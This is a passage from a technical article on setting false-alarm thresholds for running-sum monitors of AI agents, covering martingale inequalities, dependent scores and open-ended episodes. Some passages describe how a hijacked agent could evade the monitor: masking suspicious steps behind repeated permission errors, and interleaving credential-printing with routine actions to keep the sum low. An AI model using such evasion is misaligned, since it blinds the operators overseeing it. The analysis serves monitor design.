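Take the coding agent whose next score averages 0.05 after a successful command and 0.25 after "permission denied", which happens one time in four. Subtracting 0.05 or 0.25 as appropriate removes the predictable part. It also removes most of the variance. The difference between the two means accounts for

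0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.15² = 0.0075

of each score's variance of 0.01, which leaves 0.0025. Over 200 steps V falls from 2 to 0.5, and Kolmogorov's line from 14.1 to 7.1. If a hijacked agent's scores average 0.30 and its commands fail no more often than usual, the alarm now sounds at about step 35.

The hijacked agent can delay detection because it also writes the history from which the monitor predicts. If it probes for access and keeps getting permission errors, the monitor subtracts 0.25 each time. The excess is then only 0.05 a step, so the sum needs about 141 steps to reach even the lower line. The correction treats repeated errors as an innocent reason for high scores, although they may be a sign of the attack.

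The harder problem is finding the conditional mean. This is the average score over everything a benign agent might do next in its present situation, and over how the files, tools and monitor would respond. Computing it requires a model of benign behaviour, which the operator can at best estimate from past episodes when a language-model agent works on open-ended tasks. If the estimated mean is too low by 0.02 at every step, the sum drifts upwards by 4 over 200 steps.

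*Betting against the simulator* (2026) analyses one such mistake. Its monitor compares real outcomes with those from a simulator of normal behaviour. If the simulator's output doesn't depend on which action the agent took, it reproduces an average over actions, and the monitor accumulates evidence against the system even though nothing is wrong. With the most sensitive score, the false alarm comes after roughly ln(1/α)/K steps. Here α is the intended error limit and K is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per step, which measures how much the real outcomes differ from the simulated ones. For α = 1% and K = 0.05, that is about 92 steps. The divergence is largest for an agent that settles on a single action.

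### A score that is fair by construction

In one case the operator knows the conditional mean exactly. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one at random. Write p_t for these probabilities at step t, ℓ_t for the logarithm of the probability of the token drawn, and H_t for the entropy, which is the average of −log p_t over all the tokens that might have been drawn. The average of ℓ_t is then −H_t by definition, so

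D_t = ℓ_t + H_t

has conditional mean zero after any text whatsoever. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, start from this score.

For example, suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.325. D is +0.22 for the likely token and −1.98 for the unlikely one, so its mean is 0.9 × 0.22 − 0.1 × 1.98, which is zero up to rounding. The same probabilities give the conditional variance, here 0.43, so a monitor can track its variance budget exactly. This requires the system to sample from those probabilities. If it always picks the most likely token instead, D is +0.22 at every such step and the sum climbs steadily.

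For this score, Kolmogorov's inequality can give a lower alarm threshold than the Bernstein–Freedman bound, because a very improbable token can move the sum a long way. A token with probability 10⁻¹⁰ can move it by up to 23. For an alarm on unexpectedly improbable text, with a variance budget of 50 and steps of up to 23, the threshold is 70.7 under Kolmogorov's inequality and 76.7 under Bernstein–Freedman.

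Such an alarm would test whether the text came from the model's own distribution, so it could miss bad text that the model generated itself. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, studied the average of these same steps. They proved, without assuming independence or a fixed distribution, that the average tends to zero in long texts that a model generates itself. In their experiments with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the average for such texts stayed within two standard deviations of zero, even when the texts became repetitive and ungrammatical. When Llama scored a magazine article and a text by ChatGPT, the averages were several standard deviations from zero.

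Their work also gives an example of why the variance budget matters. They give a Chebyshev-type limit on how often the average strays beyond a set number of standard deviations, and justify it by treating the token distributions along a text as if they had been fixed in advance. That justification isn't valid in general, because a model could write unpredictable text until the sum was many standard deviations from zero, and then repeat one near-certain phrase for the rest of the episode. The sum and its accumulated variance would then stay nearly constant, so the deviation would remain large. Given enough time, this would happen in almost every episode.

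Ettifouri and colleagues also had to deal with repetition, because they wanted to detect when a small reasoning model gets stuck in a loop. A model that confidently repeats itself gives its next token a probability close to 1. At 0.9999, D is about 0.0009, so 200 such tokens add less than 0.2 to the sum. The score is perfectly fair, but it stays close to zero during the loop.

Ettifouri and colleagues therefore replaced it with a weighted sum of six features, measured over windows of 64 tokens. Measures of repeated phrases, and of growing confidence in them, carry more than half the weight. The monitor compares each window's score with reference scores from the same part of earlier texts, converts the result into a betting factor and adds up the logarithms with a CUSUM-style reset. Each window shares half its tokens with the one before, so part of the next score is already known when the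 current one arrives. Ettifouri and colleagues say that they have not proved the factors fair and that they set the threshold empirically.

On healthy development runs for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, that threshold was 11.4 and gave 3 alarms in 62 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. For the harder Omni-MATH problems, the threshold had to rise to 47.7 to give a similar rate, 14 alarms in 299 runs.

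After an alarm, the system went back to an earlier point in the text and tried again. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.7% to 56.4% over 1,500 runs, whereas going back at random gave 54.6%. Retrying after an alarm made no difference on Omni-MATH. The richer score was therefore somewhat useful in practice, but nobody had marked where the reasoning went wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how many loops the score caught or missed.

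### Harmful episodes

Every limit in this section applies only to benign episodes. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a monitor as valid if it rarely raises an alarm while the process fits the model of normal behaviour. Raising an alarm quickly when the process doesn't fit is a further goal to pursue among valid monitors.

The inequality can also limit how often the monitor catches a harmful agent, because its proof uses only the means and variances of the scores, not the agent's intentions. If a harmful agent's scores also have a conditional mean of 0.10 and a total variance of 2, the chance of catching it is at most 1%.

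An agent that knows roughly how the monitor scores its actions can do better still by alternating between high-scoring and routine actions. Printing a credentials file scores 0.60 and raises the running sum by 0.50. Ten routine actions at 0.05 bring the sum back to zero. By repeating this pattern, the agent can print credentials 19 times in 200 steps while the running sum never exceeds 0.50. A separate alarm for any single score above 0.50 would catch the first printing.

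## Which features of agent behaviour make the bound fail?

Kolmogorov's bound fails when the scores in a benign episode keep averaging more than the monitor subtracts. Dependence between steps is not enough to break it, because the alarm line at 14.1 holds for any agent whose steps are fair. Lasting differences between tasks raise the false-alarm rate most. Correlation between neighbouring steps that fades after a few actions has little effect on a line as high as 14.1, but it can make a lower one unreliable.

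### Why an agent's scores depend on one another

Monitors often read the whole transcript. In the setting that Sadhuka and colleagues study, the scoring model receives everything the agent has done and seen so far and returns one number per step. If the coding agent prints a credentials file at step 10, that action is still in the input at step 200 and may raise every score in between. Neighbouring scores also come from almost the same text. At step 150, for example, the monitor reads one new action and 149 old ones.

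Tasks also differ in how suspicious they look. Correcting a spelling mistake in a help page takes a few harmless edits, whereas replacing expired passwords on a server looks suspicious throughout, even if the user asked for it. The model behind the agent also matters. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, marked the errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents on computer and web tasks. On the same collection of desktop and browser tasks, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 1.9 errors per run, those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 1.0, and those on Kimi K2.5 about 0.8. If errors raise the monitor's scores, switching models also shifts the benign mean.

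Agents retry after errors, so unusual steps cluster. When agents in this study recovered from an error without help, they typically took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. But the longest recovery took 78 steps, and many errors lasted until the end of the run. Nobody scored these runs for suspicion, but if the 78 steps had averaged about 0.28 on the coding agent's monitor, they alone would have raised the running sum by 14.

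Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, had them keep a running total over many turns, and planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect.

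Other experiments found that mistakes in the context make reasoning models more error-prone too. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues put a failed solution into the prompt before asking for a new one. On a set of competition problems, the accuracy of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5's fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that both ordinary and reasoning models are more likely to get an item wrong after earlier mistakes in the same answer, though the effect is weaker when they write code. The effect may therefore be weak in the best current agents. Where it is strong, an unlucky start raises the monitor's scores for the rest of the episode.

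### Tasks with different means

Suppose a harmless task, such as the password replacement, has an average score of 0.18 per step. The monitor still subtracts 0.10, so the running sum rises by an average of 0.08 per step and reaches 14.1 at about step 177. Random variation shifts that step slightly, and by the bell-curve approximation about nine in ten such episodes end in a false alarm. Kolmogorov's inequality does not apply to this task because its condition is false here. If one benign episode in 50 is like this, these episodes alone produce a false-alarm probability of about 1.8% across all benign episodes.

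An operator may not notice the problem in the step data. For example, suppose each score is the sum of 0.10, an offset that stays the same throughout the task, and independent variation from step to step. If the offset has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the step-to-step variation has a variance of 0.0075, the total variance of a score is 0.05² + 0.0075 = 0.01. When the operator pools steps from many past episodes, the mean and standard deviation are therefore both 0.10, as in the running example.

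The final sum, however, contains the same offset 200 times. Its variance is

200² × 0.0025 + 200 × 0.0075 = 101.5,

instead of 2, and its standard deviation is about 10 instead of 1.41. If the offsets follow a bell curve, about 8% of benign episodes cross the line at 14.1. Bringing this back to 1% would take a line at about 23.5, and the hijacked agent that averages 0.30 would reach it at about step 118 instead of step 71.

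The 8% figure depends on the offsets following a bell curve. If half of all tasks average 0.05 and half average 0.15, the offsets have the same standard deviation, but the sum reaches only about 10 on the higher-scoring tasks, so false alarms are very rare. If one task in five averages 0.20 and the rest average 0.075, the standard deviation is again 0.05, but about 20% of benign episodes end in an alarm.

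Kolmogorov's line is loose enough to allow for some such differences. If the offsets follow a bell curve, a line at 14.1 keeps false alarms below 1% as long as the offsets' standard deviation is no more than about 0.03. The Bernstein–Freedman line, at 5.9, requires a standard deviation of no more than about 0.01.

The operator can detect the problem by computing the variance of the final sums from past benign episodes and comparing it with 2. Subtracting each task's own mean would restore fairness, but the operator doesn't know that mean for a new task. Estimating it from the first steps of the episode is risky, because if the hijacking has already begun, the monitor will subtract part of the attack's effect on the scores. The operator can instead set the alarm line from complete benign episodes, which already include the differences between tasks.

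### Neighbouring steps that resemble each other

Retries create a different pattern, in which a high score raises the next few scores and the effect then fades. In a simple model, the next score's expected excess over 0.10 is a fixed fraction φ of the current excess. The correlation between scores k steps apart is then φᵏ. With φ = 0.5, it falls to about 0.001 after ten steps.

Over a long episode, this multiplies the variance of the final sum by roughly (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 3 for φ = 0.5 and 19 for φ = 0.9. With 200 steps, the exact variances are 5.96 and 36.2, so the standard deviations are 2.4 and 6.0.

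For φ = 0.9, the bell curve puts the final sum above 14.1 in 0.9% of benign episodes. Other episodes cross the line and fall back before the end, but in this model they can't outnumber those that end above it. The latest score is above average at the moment of crossing, so the sum is at least as likely to end above the line as below it. The false-alarm probability is therefore between 0.9% and 1.9%. A correlation of about 0.9 between neighbouring scores is the most that still keeps false alarms within the limit when the line is at 14.1.

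For φ = 0.5, the same calculation gives a false-alarm probability of less than one in 100 million with the line at 14.1. With the line at 3.6, the probability is up to 14%, compared with 1% for independent scores.

### A predicted mean that is wrong

Subtracting a predicted score instead of a constant works only if the prediction is right. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a system that trains a small predictor on healthy runs only, measures how far each new step departs from the prediction, and accumulates the departures with a CUSUM. If healthy runs become slightly harder to predict than those in the training data, the extra error accumulates too.

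In the running example, suppose the predicted mean is 0.05 too low at every step. Over 200 steps this adds 10 to the sum and leaves only 4.1 below the alarm line for ordinary variation. The one-sided Kolmogorov bound now guarantees only that the false-alarm probability is at most 2/(2 + 4.1²), or roughly 10%. The bell curve gives an estimate of about 0.2%, so the false-alarm probability would probably stay below 1% in practice, but the operator would no longer have that guarantee.

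The same prediction error does far more harm when the operator has lowered the line on the assumption that the predictions are good, because a lower line leaves less room for error. In the earlier example, predicting scores from command failures brought Kolmogorov's line down to 7.1. An error of 0.05 per step adds up to 7.1 by about step 142, causing a false alarm in almost every benign episode.

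Predictions can also become wrong after deployment. Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that when blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, scores from runs without blocking may not describe the deployed system.

The table applies the same bell-curve approximations to the three main lines. "Up to" means the calculation gives only an upper limit.

| Benign behaviour | Line at 3.6 | Line at 5.9 | Line at 14.1 |
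|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | 1% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbours | up to 14% | up to 1.6% | practically 0 |
| Correlation of 0.9 between neighbours | up to 55% | up to 33% | up to 1.9% |
| Bell-shaped task offsets, standard deviation 0.05 | 37% | 28% | 8% |
| Predicted mean 0.05 too low | over 99% | over 99% | 0.2% |
| A task that averages 0.18 | over 99% | over 99% | about 91% |

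When scores are independent, Kolmogorov's inequality sets the alarm threshold higher than necessary, which only delays detection. The extra height is useful for dependent scores because it protects against errors in the model of benign behaviour, but the theorem can't be used to calculate how much protection it gives.

### Why zero correlation is not enough

Kolmogorov's inequality can fail even when the steps are uncorrelated, so an operator who measures correlations close to zero can't conclude that it applies. For example, let X₁ be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, each with probability 1/4. If X₁ is 1 or −1, let X₂ = −X₁/4. Otherwise let X₂ = X₁. The two steps have zero correlation, but the running sum always reaches 1 or −1 by the second step, while Kolmogorov's inequality would limit the probability of this to 25/32.

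| X₁ | X₂ | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| −1 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |

Both steps have mean zero. Their product is −0.25 in the first and last rows and 0.25 in the other two, so it averages zero and the steps are uncorrelated. Their variances, 0.625 and 0.156, add up to 0.78. If Kolmogorov's inequality applied, |S| would reach a line at 1 in at most 78% of cases. But |S| always reaches it, at either the first or the second step.

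The proof fails at the cross term. If the first step takes the sum to the line, the second always pulls it partway back, so the final sum is smaller than the maximum, and if the first step falls short, the second always takes the sum the rest of the way. This can't happen with fair steps, because the second step would have to average zero after each value of the first. It can happen with monitor scores, since multiplying every step by 0.10 and adding 0.10 gives scores between 0 and 0.20.

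The failure can grow with the number of steps. In *Pairwise Independent Random Walks can be Slightly Unbounded*, Narayanan (2018) constructed sequences of +1 and −1 steps in which any two steps are independent, a stronger condition than zero correlation. Over n steps, the expected greatest distance from zero grows like √n × log n in his construction, compared with √n when all the steps are jointly independent.

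The construction starts from a walk that drifts upwards more and more steeply until halfway, then drifts back down to around zero. Its final value looks normal, even though the walk was very high in the middle. Narayanan then shifts the starting point of this pattern at random and mixes in other sequences that cancel the remaining correlations. He proves that a bound like Kolmogorov's returns if the steps in every set of four are independent of one another. A programmer can design computer-generated random numbers to have this property, but the result doesn't help much with an agent, because its neighbouring scores come from almost the same transcript.

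### What replaces the bound for uncorrelated steps

Hans Rademacher in 1922 and Dmitrii Menshov in 1923 independently found a bound that requires only uncorrelated steps with mean zero:

P(max |S_k| ≥ λ) ≤ (2 + log₂ n)² × V/λ².

For 200 steps the extra factor is about 93, and the line for a 1% limit rises from 14.1 to 136.

*General Forms of the Menshov-Rademacher, Orlicz, and Tandori Theorems on Orthogonal Series* (Mikhailets and Murach, 2011) gives a short proof. In the running example, the proof first adds 56 steps of zero to bring the episode to 256 steps. It then divides the episode into two blocks of 128 steps, four blocks of 64, and so on down to 256 single steps. Counting the whole episode as one block, this makes nine levels.

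1. Every running sum is the total of at most nine blocks, no more than one from each level. The first 150 steps, for instance, consist of blocks of 128, 16, 4 and 2.
2. The square of a sum of nine numbers is at most nine times the sum of their squares. So S_k² is at most nine times the sum of the squares of all the blocks on all levels, whatever k is.
3. Since the steps are uncorrelated, the squares of the blocks on one level have expected values that add up to V. The nine levels together give 9V.
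4. The expected value of the highest S_k² is therefore at most 9 × 9V = 81V, and Chebyshev's argument turns this into a bound on the probability of crossing the line.

The general formula rounds 81 up to 93. The proof itself puts the line at 127.

For an episode of this length, neither figure is much better than the line at 142 from applying Chebyshev's inequality to each running sum separately, which also requires only zero correlation. Rademacher and Menshov's bound is much better in longer episodes. At 2,000 steps it puts the line at 580, compared with about 1,415 for the separate checks.

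Later work lowered the factor. Bednorz, in *A note on the Menchov-Rademacher Inequality*, quotes a rule from Chobanyan, Levental and Salehi that bounds the factor for 2n steps using the factor for n steps. Starting from the exact value of 4/3 for two steps and doubling up to 256, the rule gives a factor of 9.3. This puts the line at about 43, which the agent that averages 0.30 would still usually escape. Bednorz also cites an example in which the factor grows with the square of the logarithm of n, so no proof can remove that growth.

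All these bounds have limited use for agents, because retries and task differences usually make scores positively correlated, so even the condition of zero correlation fails.

### What remains when the dependence is arbitrary

An operator who knows only the mean and variance of each score can't rule out that the scores all move together, which would give the final sum a standard deviation of 20. The expected square of the highest running sum can't exceed 20² = 400 either, so Chebyshev's argument puts the line at √(400/0.01) = 200. But the sum can never exceed 200 × 0.90 = 180, so the alarm would never sound.

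To set a useful line, the operator has to know something about how the scores depend on one another, and a better proof wouldn't remove that need. The earlier monitor gave a score of 1 to one benign action in 82 and about 0.089 to the rest. If its high scores all fall in the same episodes, one benign episode in 82 scores 1 on every action, while the mean and standard deviation of each score stay the same. The running sum then reaches 180 in 1.2% of benign episodes, so any line low enough for an agent to reach gives false alarms in more than 1% of them.

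### Dependence that fades

When dependence fades in a known way, the operator can often turn the running sum into a martingale. Take the simple model with φ = 0.5, and write Y_k for the excess of score k over 0.10. The sum S_k rises and falls partly because each excess predicts half of itself at the next step. Adding the latest excess to the sum removes this effect. Let M_k = S_k + Y_k. Its next step is

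M_{k+1} − M_k = 2Y_{k+1} − Y_k = 2(Y_{k+1} − Y_k/2),

which is twice the prediction error and therefore fair. The total variance of M is about 6, and S can exceed M by at most 0.10, because no score is lower than 0.

Kolmogorov's one-sided inequality for M then gives a line at 24.5 for the original sum. No step of M is larger than 1.9, so if the conditional variance is also constant, the Bernstein–Freedman bound gives a line at 11.0. Since 14.1 is above 11.0, this proves that 14.1 is safe in this model without relying on the bell curve. For φ = 0.9, Kolmogorov's inequality gives a line at about 63, which the sums of most hijacked agents would not reach.

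General theorems don't require such an exact model. *A new maximal inequality and invariance principle for stationary sequences* (Peligrad and Utev, 2005) bounds the highest squared sum for any stationary sequence, meaning one whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. The bound has an extra term that measures how well the past predicts the total of the next 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps. Its constants are explicit, but the resulting line is high, at 113 for φ = 0.5. Part of that height comes from the method, which gives 28, twice Kolmogorov's line, even for independent scores.

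Exponential bounds can also hold under strong mixing, a standard condition under which events far apart in the sequence are almost independent. The mixing coefficient for gap m is the largest possible difference between the probability that events A and B both occur and the product of their separate probabilities, where A depends only on the steps up to some point and B only on steps at least m later. If this coefficient shrinks exponentially as m grows and the steps are bounded, a single sum obeys a bound similar to Bernstein's, with the covariances included in the variance and an extra factor of (log n)² on the term for large steps.

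*A note on a maximal Bernstein inequality* (Kevei and Mason, 2011) shows that if a bound of this kind holds for the sum over every block of consecutive steps, then the maximum of the running sum satisfies a bound of the same form, with a slightly smaller constant in the exponent and a larger one in front. *A More General Maximal Bernstein-type Inequality* (Kevei and Mason, 2012) extends this to the exact bound for strong mixing and to a similar one for some Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one.

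These theorems show that the bound keeps its form when dependence fades, but the operator can't calculate a threshold from them because the values of their constants are unknown. Lita da Silva's bound assumes no particular kind of dependence. It adds terms for the covariances between steps, and it also has an unspecified constant.

None of these results gives a useful false-alarm limit when tasks differ in their average score. The task shifts the score as much at step 200 as at step 1, so the mixing coefficient doesn't shrink as the gap between steps grows.

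### What a union bound can rescue

The union bound limits the chance of at least one false alarm in an episode to the sum of the chances at each check, however the checks depend on each other. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses it to show that a per-step false-alarm rate only loosely limits the rate for whole episodes. If each of n checks on a safe episode has a false-alarm rate p, the rate for the whole episode can be anywhere from p to np, up to a maximum of 100%. It is p when all the false alarms fall in the same episodes, and np when no episode has more than one. For 10 checks at 5% each, the rate is between 5% and 50%, and it is about 40% if the checks are independent.

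This makes the union bound suitable for an alarm on single scores. The limit of one error in 20,000 benign steps works even if the scores come from one transcript, the tasks differ and the agent retries. The operator only has to measure the error rate on the right mix of benign episodes. In the extreme example where one episode in 82 scores 1 at every step, one step in 82 scores 1. The operator would see this in the step data and know that even an alarm set at the highest possible score errs too often.

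An operator who sees no false alarms needs about 60,000 independent benign steps to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 20,000. Running 300 episodes of 200 steps each also gives 60,000 steps, but they provide less evidence because steps from the same episode are not independent.

To apply the union bound to a running sum, an operator needs the probability that each S_k exceeds the line, which depends on the correlations between steps. An operator who assumes independence and a normal distribution would set the line at about 5.5, calculating that the final sum has a one in 20,000 chance of exceeding it. But if task offsets are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.05, the final sum alone exceeds 5.5 in about 29% of benign episodes. The union bound is still valid, but the operator calculated the 200 probabilities being added by wrongly assuming independence.

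The union bound is still useful for combining alarms. An operator can allow a 0.5% false-alarm probability for an alarm on single scores and another 0.5% for the running sum, and the total is at most 1% however the two are related. The threshold from Kolmogorov's inequality then rises from 14.1 to 20. Checking less often also helps when the operator divides the allowed false-alarm probability among the checks. With one check every 20 steps, there are ten checks, and each can have a 0.1% false-alarm probability, but an alarm can come up to 19 steps late.

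Allowing for dependence does not correct for changes in benign behaviour since the operator measured it. Gao tested monitors on an agent that attempted each task ten times, and set the thresholds from the highest score among the safe attempts at each task, which accounted for dependence between attempts. Thresholds meant to give false alarms on at most 10% of tasks still gave them on 18.7% and 20.0% of test tasks.

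## What if the episode has no fixed length?

Kolmogorov's line depends on how long the episode can last. With a variance of 0.01 per step and a 1% limit, the line is √n for an episode of n steps: 14.1 for 200 steps, 44.7 for 2,000 and 141 for 20,000. The operator therefore has to choose a maximum length in advance. Some agents have no maximum, such as one that watches a server and repairs whatever breaks until somebody switches it off. For such an agent, a fixed line on the plain running sum will eventually give a false alarm. The operator can raise the line as the episode goes on, subtract slightly more from each score, or accept false alarms and control how often they happen.

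### Episodes that end early

The line at 14.1 still holds if the episode ends before step 200, even when the agent chooses to end it, for example because it thinks the bug is fixed. Counting the missing steps as zeros keeps the sum a martingale. The agent's decision to stop may depend on everything that has happened so far, including the running sum, but not on the score of a step it hasn't taken yet.

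*Kolmogorov's inequality for the maximum of the sum of random variables* (Kordzakhia, Novikov and Shiryaev, 2023) surveys extensions of the inequality to martingales stopped at random times. These extensions let us use the average episode length in place of the maximum. The expected square of the sum at the end of an episode is 0.01 times the expected number of steps, so the false-alarm probability is at most 0.01 × (average length)/λ². If nine benign episodes in ten last 100 steps and the tenth lasts 1,100, the average is 200 and the line stays at 14.1. This bound doesn't cover an agent that never stops, because its average length isn't finite.

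### A fixed line on an endless stream

The companion lower bound in Kolmogorov's 1928 paper shows how soon a fixed line fails. In Lo's version, if no step moves the sum by more than c in either direction, then

P(max |S_k| ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − (λ + c)²/V.

We can see why by freezing the sum when it first crosses the line. Its square then never exceeds (λ + c)², because the last step overshoots by at most c. The expected square of the frozen sum equals the expected variance accumulated before freezing. Streams that never cross accumulate all of V, so this expected variance is at least V times the chance of never crossing. That chance is therefore at most (λ + c)²/V.

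In the running example, c is 0.90. For 200 steps the bound is negative, so it gives no information. It reaches 90% when V is about 2,260, which takes about 226,000 steps. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take that many steps in about 26 days.

The bound includes falls in the running sum to −14.1 as well as rises to 14.1. The last column below gives the estimated chance of an upward crossing alone, with the line fixed at 14.1, based on the bell curve and the reflection principle.

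| Steps | Kolmogorov's upper bound, either direction | Lower bound, either direction | Bell-curve estimate, upward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | none | practically 0 |
| 2,000 | 10% | none | 0.2% |
| 20,000 | 100% | none | 32% |
| 226,000 | 100% | 90% | 77% |

The line is high enough to keep the estimate at or below 1% for about 3,000 steps. After that, false alarms become common, and on an endless stream the sum is certain to cross the line upward, although the average wait is infinite. If the average wait were finite, the sum at the alarm would average zero, because every step is fair, but the sum is at least 14.1 at every alarm.

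Wang and Ramdas point out that a Chebyshev limit raised in proportion to √t, as if each step were the last, is certain to give a false alarm eventually. For bell-shaped scores, that would happen far later than any system will run. But an operator who knows only the variance can't rule out scores that, at step t, jump by √t with probability 0.01/t and are otherwise zero. With such scores, the false-alarm probability is nearly 6% after 200 steps and keeps growing.

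### A line that rises fast enough

In 1955 Jaroslav Hájek and Alfréd Rényi extended Kolmogorov's inequality to lines that rise. Let b₁, b₂, … be the height of the line at each step, never decreasing, and let σ_k² be the variance of step k. Then

P(|S_k| ≥ b_k for some k) ≤ σ₁²/b₁² + σ₂²/b₂² + …

Each step uses part of the allowed false-alarm probability, and it uses less when the line is higher. A step with variance 0.01 uses 0.01/400 if the line is at 20, and a hundredth of that if the line is at 200. For a constant line, the formula reduces to Kolmogorov's.

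For example, suppose the line stays at 20 for the first 200 steps and then equals one tenth of the step number. The first 200 steps add 200 × 0.01/400, or 0.5%, to the bound on the false-alarm probability. All later steps add at most another 0.5%, because each step's term is inversely proportional to the square of the step number. The total stays within 1% however long the agent runs.

Hájek and Rényi assumed independent steps. *On a General Approach to the Strong Laws of Large Numbers* (2014) credits Y. S. Chow with extending their inequality in 1960 to the kind of process that Doob's inequality covers, so the rising line also works for fair steps. Kuo, Rodda and Watson prove Chow's version in a more abstract setting in *The Hájek-Rényi-Chow maximal inequality and a strong law of large numbers* (2019). A direct proof gives a lower line than the general method in the 2014 paper, which derives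 the inequality from Kolmogorov's with an extra factor of 9 on the right-hand side and so would triple the height of the line.

If a hijacked agent averages 0.30 from the first step, its sum reaches this line at step 100, compared with step 71 for Kolmogorov's line. A later hijacking takes much longer to detect. If it begins at step 1,000 with the sum at zero, the line is already at 100 and rises by 0.10 a step while the sum rises by 0.20, so the alarm sounds at about step 2,000.

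The line can rise more slowly if it starts higher. Its height can grow as the step number raised to any power above one half. With a power of 0.6, the line has to start at 34.6 instead of 20, but by step 2,000 it reaches only 138, compared with 200 for the straight line.

This approach fails without fairness. Ndiaye and Lo (2012), in *On Hàjek-Rényi type inequality and application*, quote a version that holds however the steps depend on each other, but it adds terms for pairs of steps. When the steps have equal variance, the sum of these terms is finite only if the alarm line rises faster than in proportion to the step number. Each step adds at most 0.90 to the running sum, so such a line would eventually be too high for even an agent with the highest possible scores to trigger the alarm.

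### An allowance at every step

A simpler method is to subtract the benign mean plus an extra amount, called an allowance, from each score. With a benign mean of 0.10 and an allowance of 0.05, the monitor subtracts 0.15, so the total drifts downwards on benign work and rarely reaches a fixed threshold.

The Dubins–Savage inequality, introduced earlier, gives the threshold. If V_t is the accumulated conditional variance, then

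P(S_t ≥ a + bV_t at some t) ≤ 1/(1 + ab).

If the conditional variance never exceeds 0.01, V_t is at most 0.01t. An allowance of 0.05 per step corresponds to b = 0.05/0.01 = 5. A 1% limit requires ab = 99, so a = 19.8. The monitor subtracts 0.15 from every score and keeps its threshold at 19.8 for as long as the agent runs.

A larger allowance lowers the threshold but also removes more of the attacker's excess:

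| Allowance | Threshold for a 1% limit | Steps to detect an agent averaging 0.30 from the start | Average needed for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49.5 | 275 | above 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 19.8 | 132 | above 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 9.9 | 99 | above 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 6.6 | 132 | above 0.25 |

Detection is fastest when the allowance is half the excess that the operator wants to detect. For the hijacked agent that averages 0.13, the allowance would be 0.015 and the threshold 66, and detection would take about 4,400 steps.

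The allowance also protects against an error in the benign mean. If the true mean is 0.12 instead of 0.10, the sum of the centred scores rises by 0.02 a step on average, and without an allowance it would eventually cross any fixed threshold. Subtracting the 0.02 from an allowance of 0.05 leaves 0.03, which corresponds to b = 3, and the limit on false alarms rises only from 1% to 1.7%.

### What unlimited validity costs

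Bounds based on variance alone become substantially looser when they must cover episodes of any length. Howard and colleagues compare the Dubins–Savage line with the one-sided Chebyshev bound at a single step. For the same error limit, the best line is twice as high as the one-sided bound at that step. In the running example, the line starts at 14.07, which is Kolmogorov's one-sided threshold for 200 steps, and climbs to 28.1 by step 200, so it is never lower than the threshold it replaces.

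Exponential bounds can drop the fixed length without becoming weaker. Freedman's bound gives a flat threshold of 5.5 for 200 steps. Howard and colleagues extend it to a sloping line that reaches 5.5 at step 200 and keeps the same error limit for all time. Here the line starts at 3.3 and rises by 0.011 per step. Because it stays below 5.5 until step 200, it is also the better choice when the operator knows the length. An agent whose scores average 0.30 from the start crosses the sloping line at about step 18, compared with step 28 for the flat one.

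With an allowance of 0.05, the same exponential method lowers the threshold from 19.8 to 1.5. David Blackwell proved in 1997 that a sum of fair steps between −1 and 1 ever reaches a + bt with probability at most e^(−2ab). For scores in an interval of length 1, the same argument gives e^(−8ab) and a threshold of 11.5, which is lower than the Dubins–Savage threshold even though it doesn't use the variance. The Dubins–Savage inequality is therefore mainly useful for unbounded scores.

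No method can keep the line arbitrarily low. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a sum of bounded fair steps keeps returning to heights close to √(2V ln ln V), where V is the accumulated variance. The sum is certain to cross any line that stays a fixed percentage below this curve. The curve rises only slightly faster than the standard deviation, and after two million steps it is at about 303, or 2.1 standard deviations.

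A straight line eventually rises much faster than this. Herbert Robbins obtained a curve that grows like √(t ln t) by averaging over lines with many different slopes. Wang and Ramdas match the slower rate of the iterated logarithm for scores with a known limit on their variance and no limit on their size. They do this by reducing the influence of extreme scores instead of adding up the raw values.

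The table gives the height of each line for the plain running sum, with 0.10 subtracted per step and a 1% limit.

| Line | Step 200 | Step 2,000 | Step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov, if the episode must end at that step | 14.1 | 44.7 | 141 |
| Hájek–Rényi, one tenth of the step number | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Dubins–Savage, allowance of 0.05 | 29.8 | 120 | 1,020 |
| Exponential straight line, tuned for step 200 | 5.5 | 25 | 223 |
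| Robbins's curve, using only the range | 28 | 95 | 320 |

### Resetting the total

All these lines are slow to detect an attack that begins late. With an allowance of 0.05, a thousand benign steps lower the total to about −50. If the agent's scores then start averaging 0.30, the total rises by 0.15 per step and takes 465 steps to reach the threshold of 19.8. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 only reduces this to about 340 steps.

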